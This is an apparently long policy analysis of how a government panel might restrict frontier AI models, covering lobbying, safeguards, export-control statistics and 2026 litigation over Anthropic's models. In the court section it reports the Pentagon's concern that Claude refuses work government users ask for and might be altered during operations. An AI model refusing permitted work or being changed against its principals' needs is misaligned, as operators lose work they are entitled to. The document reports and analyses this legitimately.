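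The usual objection to a permanent panel is that it gives lobbyists a permanent target. Dean Ball makes this argument against a central AI regulator, which he thinks other industries would lobby to protect them from AI. Companies that appear before the same officials every month can also learn their preferences, hire their former colleagues and slowly persuade them that the industry's view is common sense. Companies have less time to gain that kind of influence over an emergency order written in a day by officials who have never handled such a case.

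The two sides may be measuring different things, one the share of decisions that outside influence distorts and the other the total number. Suppose the government makes two improvised decisions a year and outside influence distorts one of them. A permanent body might decide 36 cases a year and get a tenth of them wrong for the same reason. It would be far more reliable in any one case, but it would produce between three and four distorted decisions a year instead of one. Which system is worse depends on how serious the mistakes are and whether anyone can correct them. Mistakes by Rasser's agency would be easier to correct, because it would have to publish its findings and a developer could challenge them in court.

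BIS is a problem for the strongest version of Rasser's claim. It is a permanent body with detailed regulations and a formal interagency process, yet companies reportedly still get results by calling its head. Formal rules therefore don't guarantee less capture. And if officials could still restrict models through export controls after a new body was created, lobbyists could target both it and BIS.

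An interagency panel's size protects it from developers that lobby departments separately, but not from one that can reach the President. Suppose a developer with a weak case has a 20% chance of persuading any one official. That is its chance of success at an agency where a single head decides. On the model panel, one department usually argues the case and the other six vote, so the developer needs at least three votes for the tie that would end the restriction. If the six officials decide independently, its chance falls to about 10%. But if all six would follow an instruction from the President, the developer needs to persuade only the President, and its chance is back to 20%.

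### Safeguards

Rasser lists several protections for a new agency. A President who created a panel by executive order could adopt only some of them.

| Safeguard | Influence it mainly limits | Possible without a new statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | White House | In name only |
| Cooling-off rules | Industry | Partly |
| Public funding | Industry | Only from money Congress has already approved |
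| Several accredited evaluators | Rivals, and White House control of testing | Yes, for developers that agree to take part |
| Published written findings | All three | Yes, until a President drops the requirement |
| Audit by GAO | All three | Yes, but with no guaranteed schedule |

**Fixed terms** stop a President or cabinet secretary from replacing officials after an unwelcome decision. Staggering the terms also stops a new President from replacing everyone at once. An executive order can announce a five-year term, but it cannot stop the President from dismissing the official in the second year. Even a statute may not fully solve this. In 2020, the Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal that Congress had given the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Fixed terms would also do little for the model panel's voting members, who would keep their ordinary jobs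 in departments run by the President's appointees. They would mainly help its chair, who has no vote but controls how the file is prepared.

**Cooling-off rules** make officials wait before working for companies they have judged. Without them, a member who hopes for a job at an AI company might avoid offending it. Federal law bars former officials from representing a company in a specific case they handled, but it generally lets them take a job there. A President can ask appointees to sign a stricter pledge and can also cancel it, as Clinton and Trump both did shortly before leaving office. A long waiting period would make it harder to recruit panel members, because most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A reasonable compromise might be a wait of one or two years, combined with a rule that officials who come from a developer stay out of its cases.

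Public funding keeps the panel from depending on fees. The H200 arrangement shows the danger of payments that depend on approval, and even a flat fee could make officials reluctant to lose a large customer. A President could have departments lend staff to a panel, but annual spending laws have long barred departments from jointly funding an interagency board without specific approval from Congress. Public funding also exposes the panel to political pressure, since lawmakers can cut its budget after a decision they dislike. Multi-year funding would weaken that threat.

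**Several accredited evaluators** would be the best protection against a misleading report from a rival. If two testers without ties to the companies reproduced the result, the reporting company's motives would matter much less. Having several evaluators would also let the panel check CAISSI's work. Developers might choose the most lenient tester, but the panel could prevent that by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from public funds. It could do this by contract under an executive order, but only a statute could require an unwilling developer to give them access to its model.

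Written findings take little effort to produce and make it possible to compare cases. If Commerce had published its reasons for approving each Chinese chip buyer, outsiders could have checked whether officials had confirmed that the buyer had a working office. A panel can still hide its true reasons in a written decision, but this is harder over many cases, because a panel that excuses a weakness in one company's model has to explain why it restricted another model with the same weakness.

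**GAO audits** could uncover patterns that no single developer would see, such as faster decisions for companies that had met senior officials. GAO already reviews executive bodies when Congress asks. A statute could require an audit every two years and guarantee access to classified files, which agencies may otherwise resist sharing. The audits would come too late to help a developer whose model was offline, and officials could ignore the recommendations. Rasser would therefore combine the audits with a sunset, a date on which the agency's legal authority expires unless Congress renews it. Congress would then have a reason to read the audit, but lobbyists would also know when to push for weaker rules.

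None of these safeguards deals directly with private contacts like those in the accounts of Jassy's report, the Nvidia lawyer's emails and Kessler's invitation to call him. A President could order panel members and their staff to record every conversation about a pending case and give both sides a summary, with secret details removed. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have learned in June who had made the accusation and what it was. The rule would be harder to apply to the President, who could still take a call from a chief executive and tell the departments how to vote.

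## Whether security agencies prevail by default

An interagency panel could favor one of its own members even if it resisted all outside lobbying. Some critics of the existing panels say security agencies win by default, because no other official wants to be blamed for overruling a warning. Others say the opposite, that the department hosting a committee overrides the security agencies to protect its own mission. Figures from the export committees, ISCAP and the VEP bear on these claims. CFIUS provides less evidence because its members settle nearly everything by consensus.

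### Commerce and the other export agencies

Disputes over export licenses are rare. Mi-Yong Kim, the former Operating Committee chair, wrote in the Bass, Berry & Sims article that agencies had traditionally escalated about 1% of applications to the committee and appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions to ACEP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* give similar rates.

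| Fiscal year | Applications processed | Reviewed by the Operating Committee | Appealed to ACEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40,765 | 446 (1.1%) | 33 (7.4% of committee cases) |
| 2023 | 37,943 | 614 (1.6%) | 45 (7.3% of committee cases) |

Kim denied that the chair routinely ignored the Defense Department. She wrote that most of the chair's recent rulings followed unanimous advice from the agencies, and that the chair departed from Defense's advice only when the facts did not support that advice or the advice did not meet the regulatory test for a denial. But Kim had made many of those rulings herself, and outsiders cannot check her claims because BIS does not publish the votes.

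Most rulings were unanimous, even though cases reach the committee only because agencies disagree. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) suggests one explanation. Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because BIS then had to share more information about the application. After reading that information, they may have had no objection left. If so, the number of escalated cases overstates how often the departments really disagree.

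The low appeal rate is just as hard to interpret. Agencies may appeal few rulings because they accept the rest, or because they can't get a senior official's signature within the five-day deadline. A 2023 report by Representative Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, mentioned the deadline when criticizing the process, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*.

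McCaul's main complaint in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) was that BIS "routinely ignores" important advice from national security and foreign policy agencies. Representative Rich McCormick repeated the charge on the House floor in March 2024, according to the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024). He cited BIS statistics showing a 60% increase in nonconsensus decisions between fiscal 2017 and 2019, but then wrongly told the House that BIS had ignored everyone else's objections 60% of the time. A 60% increase could mean a rise from 10 such decisions to 16, out of hundreds of cases. The law firm Kelley Drye's summary of McCaul's report, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, also describes the figure as an increase.

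McCormick gave a better statistic, saying that in more than 10% of cases the chair appeared to have taken a position that only one other committee member supported. Commerce supplies both the chair and a member, so the one supporter could have been the chair's own department. That would be worrying, but it doesn't show who was right about the exports.

GAO's audit contains the clearest evidence that Commerce has overridden other agencies. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had not consulted the other agencies, and Defense officials discovered the changes only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications.

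BIS told GAO that it had removed conditions from five of the seven licenses and had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It said that the conditions it removed repeated promises the exporter had already made in three cases, and concerned goods or uses that were not part of the transaction in two. BIS relied on a 2014 memo it had sent the agencies about standard license terms. Defense officials replied that the leaders of both agencies agreed the memo did not let BIS act alone.

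If BIS described the conditions accurately, removing them may have done little harm. The procedure was still poor, because the agency whose condition BIS removed had no chance to say why it mattered. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the committee instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, since the committee had already settled all seven cases before BIS changed the licenses. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other agencies first.

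Seven licenses are too few to show how often this happens, especially since Defense found them by accident. But they show that a host department can gain an advantage after the vote, when its staff write the final document. An AI panel could prevent this by requiring every voting member to see the text of an order before the panel issues it.

A policy change can affect outcomes far more than such edits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses to supply companies on the Entity List. In the last three quarters of 2025, the bureau granted 16 new licenses. The same four departments sat on the committees throughout, so neither Commerce's role as host nor the voting rules can explain the change.

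### The Export Dispute Resolution Act

McCormick's remedy is the *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (H.R. 7962, 2026). Currently, the Operating Committee "may" decide certain listed disputes by majority vote. The bill would change "may" to "shall" and add disputes about exports to Russia and to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China. If no position won a majority, the chair would decide.

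Defense could not control these cases alone. It would need two of the other three departments to outvote Commerce, because a 2–2 split would leave the decision to the chair, who works for Commerce. The bill is therefore milder than the 2021 amendment that Kim opposed, which she said would have let any single agency dominate the process.

The bill might not affect all the cases behind McCormick's 10% figure. If only the Commerce member supported the chair, the other three departments could have won a vote. If the Commerce member and one other department's member supported the chair, the split was 2–2 and the chair would still have decided.

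The House passed an identical bill in March 2024. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby News' *H.R. 6602* lists no further action. McCormick introduced the new version in March 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 on April 22 to send it to the full House (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June he also offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

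The bill could matter to AI developers even when no embargoed country is involved. If the government classed frontier models as an emerging technology, a category already on the list, the bill would require votes on disputed licenses. The other three departments could then outvote Commerce. That would help a developer only if those departments were less worried about the model than Commerce was.

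### ISCAP's reversals

ISCAP's record is the best evidence that security agencies can lose. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) gives results for two recent years and for the panel's whole history to that point. ISOO published figures for an earlier period.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld | Share with more released |
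|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 to September 1999 | 55 | 24 | 21 | 10 | 82% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 998 | 1,367 | 803 | 75% |

The panel's membership makes this record more impressive. In November 2019, four of its six regular members came from the National Security Council, the Pentagon's intelligence office, the Justice Department's National Security Division and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If security officials always sided with each other, appellants would seldom have won anything. *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credits majority voting, which prevents any single agency from keeping a document secret by refusing to agree. The post appeared on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that often requests secret records.

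The 75% figure may also overstate how tough the panel is. A partial release might reveal most of a report or only one more sentence. ISOO notes that many appeals reach the panel without any initial decision by the agency, so sometimes the panel may not have been overturning a considered refusal.

The fall to 53% in 2019 is weak evidence that the panel's attitude changed, because the panel decided only 24 appeals that year and a single appeal can cover many documents. Still, citing only the 2018 figure would give a very different impression from citing only the 2019 one.

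Officials can more easily overrule an agency about a Cold War document than about an AI model that criminals might use tomorrow. Releasing an old document by mistake often does limited harm, but a panel on frontier models would have to worry that a mistake could do much more. ISCAP's history therefore shows that security agencies need not dominate a panel, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would win on a panel about frontier models.

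### The NSA's disclosure rate and EternalBlue

In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the software flaws that went through its internal review. This sounds like a process in which the defensive side nearly always wins. But the figure covered only products made or used in the United States, and it left out several things that matter more than the number of flaws:

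- **Severity.** An agency could disclose 91 minor flaws, keep nine that opened millions of computers to attack, and truthfully report a rate of 91%.
- **Timing.** A flaw counts as disclosed even if the agency used it for years first. Reuters reported in November 2015, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often did use flaws before telling the makers.
- **Scope.** The rate covers only flaws that entered the review, so it does not show how many stayed outside it.
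- **Disagreement.** The NSA also protects military networks and may have wanted to disclose most of the flaws itself.

The remaining 9% included flaws that the makers fixed before the NSA could notify them, so the agency had not fought to keep all of them secret. To judge bias, an outsider would need to know how often an intelligence agency asked to keep a flaw secret and was overruled, but the government has not published that figure.

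EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over other computers on a network. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The NSA warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June the NotPetya attack, which also used EternalBlue, caused damage that the White House later estimated at $10 billion.

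Many victims had not installed Microsoft's patch, so the NSA's delay was not the only cause. The tool also reportedly produced valuable intelligence, though outsiders cannot measure how valuable. But earlier disclosure would have given computer owners years to protect themselves instead of two months. The flaw would have counted as just one case in the 9%, or even in the 91%, since the NSA did eventually tell Microsoft.

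It is not publicly known whether an interagency board ever reviewed EternalBlue, so the case is not evidence that the VEP's members deferred to the NSA. It does show why an AI panel should report how serious its cases are as well as how many it hears. A panel might overrule the NSA on nine minor restrictions and defer to it on the one that kept a leading AI model off the market.

### What win rates leave out

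Even complete figures on who won each dispute would not show whether a panel is biased, because agencies choose which cases to contest. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein similarly argued that people settle the lawsuits whose result they can predict, so the cases that reach a judge are unusually uncertain.

Suppose we could score the security objection to each export from 0 to 100. A neutral committee would deny a license when the score reached 50. A committee biased toward Defense would deny it at 30. If everyone knew about the bias, Commerce would not defend an application that scored 45, and Defense would not contest one that scored 10. They would argue only about applications close to 30, and Defense might win half of them. Under the neutral committee, they would argue about applications close to 50, and Defense might again win half.

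The win rate is the same under both committees, but the biased committee also blocks the exports that score between 30 and 50. Those cases never appear as disputes because Commerce has already given up on them.

McCormick complained that BIS had denied less than 2% of license applications over six months in 2020 and 2021 while approving $100 billion worth for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. BIS said that the dollar values came from applicants' estimates and weren't always accurate. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that export lawyers and BIS attribute the high approval rate partly to companies not applying when they expect a denial. A low denial rate may therefore occur under a strict policy as well as a lenient one. The 16 licenses that BIS granted in 2025 are equally hard to judge without knowing how many companies applied.

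At ISCAP, the people appealing choose the cases. A small group of researchers has filed most of the appeals, according to LLRX, and they probably have a good idea of which secrets have become harmless. The National Archives presentation lists the three people who received the most decisions from 2015 to 2019. The panel released more material from 363 of their 412 documents, or 88%. Their individual rates ranged from 69% to 96%, so the choice of documents seems to affect the result greatly.

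ISCAP's staff also choose which appeals the panel hears first, favoring old appeals, first-time appellants and subjects the panel has not considered. In 2019 the panel decided 24 appeals and left 1,286 waiting, so the decided cases may not resemble the rest.

An AI panel's win-loss record would leave out restrictions that developers accept without a challenge. OpenAI, for example, agreed to delay GPT-5.6 without contesting the government's request, and that would not count as a loss for the developer. If developers challenged only the restrictions with the weakest justification, they could win most of their cases even if the panel were heavily biased toward the security agencies.

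Better evidence would require a record of what each department recommended in every case, disputed or not, before it learned the others' views. Reviewers could then take a random sample of uncontested restrictions and judge the evidence without knowing the result. If H.R. 7962 became law, researchers could also compare decisions on similar exports to China before and after votes became compulsory.

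### A vote count for frontier models

Past win rates are a poor guide, but one can work out how much power a panel's rules would give the security agencies. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 names six offices that help design the government's system for frontier models. Suppose each had a seat on a panel and voted according to its main mission.

| Office | Main mission | Assumed vote |
|---|---|---|
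| Defense, through the NSA | Foreign intelligence and military networks | Restrict |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Protection of civilian networks | Restrict |
| National Cyber Director | National cybersecurity policy | Restrict |
| Treasury | The economy and financial system | Release |
| President's science adviser | Research and technology | Release |
| Commerce, through its standards institute | Technical standards and industry | Release |

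The vote is 3–3, so the panel's rules decide the outcome. Adding the State Department as a civilian member makes it 4–3 for release.

| Rule | Six offices | With State added |
|---|---|---|
| An NSA chair decides alone | Restrict | Restrict |
| A Commerce chair decides alone | Release | Release |
| Majority vote, with an NSA chair breaking ties | Restrict | Release |
| Majority vote, with a Commerce chair breaking ties | Release | Release |
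| Majority vote, with the burden of proof on the government, so a tie ends the restriction | Release | Release |
| Majority vote, with the burden of proof on the developer, so a tie keeps the restriction | Restrict | Release |

The order already uses something close to the first rule to decide which models are covered, so consulting more civilian offices would not change the outcome if the NSA Director disagreed with them.

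With State on the panel, the burden of proof still matters if someone abstains. If State abstains, for example, the others could split 3–3. The model would then go back on sale if the government needs a majority to keep the restriction, but the restriction would stay if the developer needs a majority of those present to lift it, as an appellant does at ISCAP.

The burden of proof can also change how a member votes. A Treasury official might think there is a 40% chance that a model would significantly increase the risk of serious harm. The official would vote for release if the government had to show that this was more likely than not, but would vote to restrict if the developer had to show that the chance was below 20%. On the panel of six, that change turns a tie into a 4–2 vote for restriction.

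Civilian members may also defer to a security warning. Suppose each has a 25% chance of doing so, independently of the others, and a tie ends the restriction. On the panel of six, a restriction then needs four votes, so at least one of the three civilians must defer, and the chance of that is about 58%. Adding State brings the number of civilians to four, but a restriction still needs only one of them to defer, so the chance rises to about 68%.

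If ties keep a restriction in place, adding one civilian to the panel of six helps the developer, because the three security offices would otherwise always win. If ties end a restriction, one extra civilian can slightly hurt the developer, because an odd number of members removes the possibility of a tie. A second extra civilian would then lower the security offices' chance of winning to about 37%, since they would need two civilians to defer.

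The model panel has different members, and the department that wants the restriction doesn't vote. If Defense brings a case, Homeland Security is the only clear security agency among the remaining six. It needs three of the other five to defer, which has about a 10% chance of happening. But Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and Justice investigates spies. If both always vote with Homeland Security, they need only one of the remaining three departments to defer, and the chance rises back to 58%.

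The result therefore depends heavily on how a few departments are classified, and the events of 2026 show that these labels are unreliable. Commerce imposed the restriction on Fable 5, although its mission would suggest a vote for release. The science adviser's office was one of the two offices behind the request to delay GPT-5.6. On ISCAP, by contrast, officials from security offices have often voted to release secrets. A President's instructions could also override all of these missions.

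A vote count is still useful for choosing rules, because it shows which rules would protect a developer even if every security office voted for restriction. Letting the chair decide alone is the most dangerous arrangement. Placing the burden of proof on the government helps in close cases, and it works better when the panel has several civilian members willing to disagree.

### Evidence that only one agency holds

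A member cannot disagree effectively without seeing the evidence. GAO found this problem on the export committees, where BIS, the host agency, keeps some of the important files. BIS's reports on the reliability of foreign buyers, for example, are on a classified website that only a few officials at Defense and Energy can use. Energy officials said they did not always know a report existed, so they might not think to search for it.

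The NSA could have a similar advantage on a frontier model, because the executive order does not say which results of the classified tests the other officials may see. They might receive only a conclusion that the model is dangerous.

Trusting such a conclusion can be reasonable. Suppose a civilian member initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and the NSA gives warnings for 90% of dangerous models. If it also gives false warnings for 10% of harmless models, a warning should raise the member's estimate to about 79%. But if it gives false warnings for 40% of harmless models, the estimate should rise to only 49%, just short of what the model panel requires.

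A member who votes with the NSA every time might be using good judgment or showing bias, depending on how often the agency's warnings are wrong. Nobody outside the agency can work out that error rate from the votes. The panel would need to record the agency's warnings and have independent testers check them later. That would work fairly well for claims about a model's abilities, since testers can repeat an experiment. It would be harder to check a warning about an attack that the resulting restriction may have prevented.

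ISCAP avoids much of this difficulty because its members' representatives can examine the disputed document before the vote. They also consult specialists, compare the document with what the government has already released, and can invite experts from the agencies to explain the danger of releasing it. They may still depend on an agency to explain why a particular name or date is sensitive, but they can check that explanation against the document.

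The model panel could adopt a similar rule: every voting member receives the same file at the same time, and the panel ignores any evidence that a department refuses to show them. The department would then have a strong reason to share what it knows. However, an intelligence agency might drop a justified case to protect a source, leaving a dangerous model on sale. To reduce that risk, the panel could let a small group of experts with security clearances examine the most sensitive evidence and tell the members whether it supports the warning. The chair, not the agency, would choose these experts.

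## What courts can review and whom a panel could bind

Even a panel that saw all the evidence and voted independently could fail to protect a developer if a security agency could ignore its ruling or get the same result under another law. The developer would then need to go to court. Fairness therefore depends on whether a developer can challenge a decision in court and whether a panel's ruling would bind the agencies and the President.

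### Challenges to export controls and CFIUS decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people sue over most federal agencies' decisions. A judge can cancel a decision that breaks the law or is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason. But in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted officials' work under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's rules on hearings, public comment and judicial review, except in a few proceedings such as those over penalties.

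A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute. The second argument rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass in 2025. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made that argument after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. It said Congress had not authorized listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to prove a clear violation of the statute.

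A developer in Anthropic's position would therefore struggle to get a court to consider whether a jailbreak was dangerous, or whether officials had compared the model with rival models. Anthropic had its best evidence on those two questions.

Courts have a similarly narrow role in foreign investment. By law, they may not review the President's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it, and any suit over the committee's actions must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. But one company won an important case there.

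In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase. The committee told Ralls to stop construction, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects, but nobody showed the company the evidence against it.

Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the ban on reviewing the President's decision did not stop judges from asking whether the procedure had been fair. Ralls had owned the projects, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled it to notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The government could keep the classified evidence secret.

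The court left Obama's order in place, and in 2015 Ralls settled on terms that let it sell the wind farms to another buyer. In three years of litigation, the company had won the right to see some of the evidence, but no court decided whether the wind farms threatened the Navy.

An AI developer could use the Ralls ruling only if the government had taken something that belonged to the developer. A company whose model is already on sale has contracts and customers to lose, so it has a stronger claim than a company waiting for permission to launch, which officials may be free to refuse. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks facing AI rules, Mark and Scher (2025) advise regulators to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

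In January 2025, Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel tried to extend the Ralls ruling by arguing that CFIUS's review of their deal was a sham because President Biden had already made up his mind. The court never ruled on the argument because the sale later went through. It remains unclear whether a company can win by showing that the President prejudged its case. The answer would matter a great deal to an AI developer that the President had publicly attacked.

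### The legality of the June order

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter to Anthropic four days after he sent it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a rule about exports that help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the restriction covered foreigners of almost every kind, and he did not explain in the letter how Fable or Mythos would help those services. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which fits better but still requires an export.

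When a customer in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on its server, and the customer receives answers but never sees the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The deemed-export rule, which applies to foreigners inside the United States, covers only a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat a conversation with Fable as a release. The order had a stronger legal basis for any of Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights.

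Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But an engineer can also work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. If sharing a program is not a release just because someone could slowly and with difficulty reconstruct its source code, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

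The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory could justify restricting some dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. The Treasury could not easily have acted instead. Its sanctions cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers law behind them exempts "informational materials", which may include what a model writes.

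Legion LegalTech made several of these arguments when it sued on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had a contract to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic distanced itself from the suit, saying when Bloomberg asked about it that it was "grateful to the administration", as Gizmodo recounts. A developer negotiating with officials has good reason not to sue them, so its customers may be the only ones willing to challenge an order in court.

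Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court is publicly known to have ruled on their legality. Courts usually will not decide a challenge to an order that is no longer in force. They make exceptions when officials could easily do the same thing again, or when such orders always end too soon for a judge to review them. Legion could argue that both exceptions apply, since Commerce never promised not to repeat the restriction and the first one lasted only 18 days. Even so, an agency can often avoid an unfavorable precedent by withdrawing a restriction before a court rules.

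Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. Rasser calls the doctrine central to that ruling, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

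The doctrine could plausibly apply to frontier AI. In June an official used an export law to take a product away from millions of people, many of them Americans in the United States. Commerce could answer that Congress did give it power over emerging technology, and that judges should be more cautious about applying the doctrine to national security. Mark and Scher favor official approval for the release of frontier models, but they expect the doctrine to require new legislation. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes a similar point about Executive Order 14409, which cites no statute that would have allowed the President to make its reviews compulsory.

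### Two rulings on the Pentagon's designation

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and two courts reached opposite results. The Pentagon had relied on two statutes with different definitions and different routes to court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
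| The risk comes from | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense | Head of the agency |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review these actions |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not rebut that evidence. It argued instead that it could not trust the company, partly because of what Michael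 called its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. The officials' conduct suggested they did not really fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

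The Pentagon had also failed to follow required procedures. The statute requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives anyone had considered. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation to Hegseth relied on one from the chief information officer. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors. Lin also found no legal basis for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, though she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

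In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of much the same dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether Claude's terms allowed its use in an ongoing military operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

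The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It reasoned that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had promptly told the company why and let it respond. Michael's memo partly supports both courts, because it complains about Anthropic's terms as well as its statements to the press.

Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the Ralls decision, dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The definition covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. If "manipulate" means something like sabotage, a supplier that openly states its limits is not a risk. If it means any deliberate change that stops a product from working as the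 buyer wants, Anthropic may well be one. At the hearing in May, Henderson said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The government's case is stronger for future models than for the one already installed. Katsas said at the same hearing that the Pentagon would need a new, totally different model within months. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, so officials would have to explain why those tests could not reveal an unwanted refusal. A panel with its own testers could examine directly whether the tests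 can reveal one, while the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable.

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes it harder for contractors to know what counts as a supply-chain risk. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

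The two cases also show how much a company's protection depends on the judge it gets. Anthropic filed both on March 9. The California court temporarily blocked the first designation after 17 days, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). After 30 days, the D.C. Circuit let the second stay in force during the case. Its judges called the questions "novel and difficult" and were not sure they could review the designation yet, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. They gave more weight to the Pentagon's needs during a war than to one company's finances. The final rulings took 171 and 200 days.

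### The Federal Acquisition Security Council

The 2018 act that the Pentagon used also created an interagency body for judging risky suppliers, the Federal Acquisition Security Council. Its members come from the White House budget office, the General Services Administration, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies, Justice, Defense and Commerce. The council can recommend that the government exclude a supplier or remove its products. It must first notify the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence then decides whether to order the exclusion or removal.

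But the act also lets each agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own contracts without the council's recommendation, and Hegseth used this power. Judge Lin's order names only Pentagon officials as recommending the parallel designation, so the council appears to have had no part in the decision.

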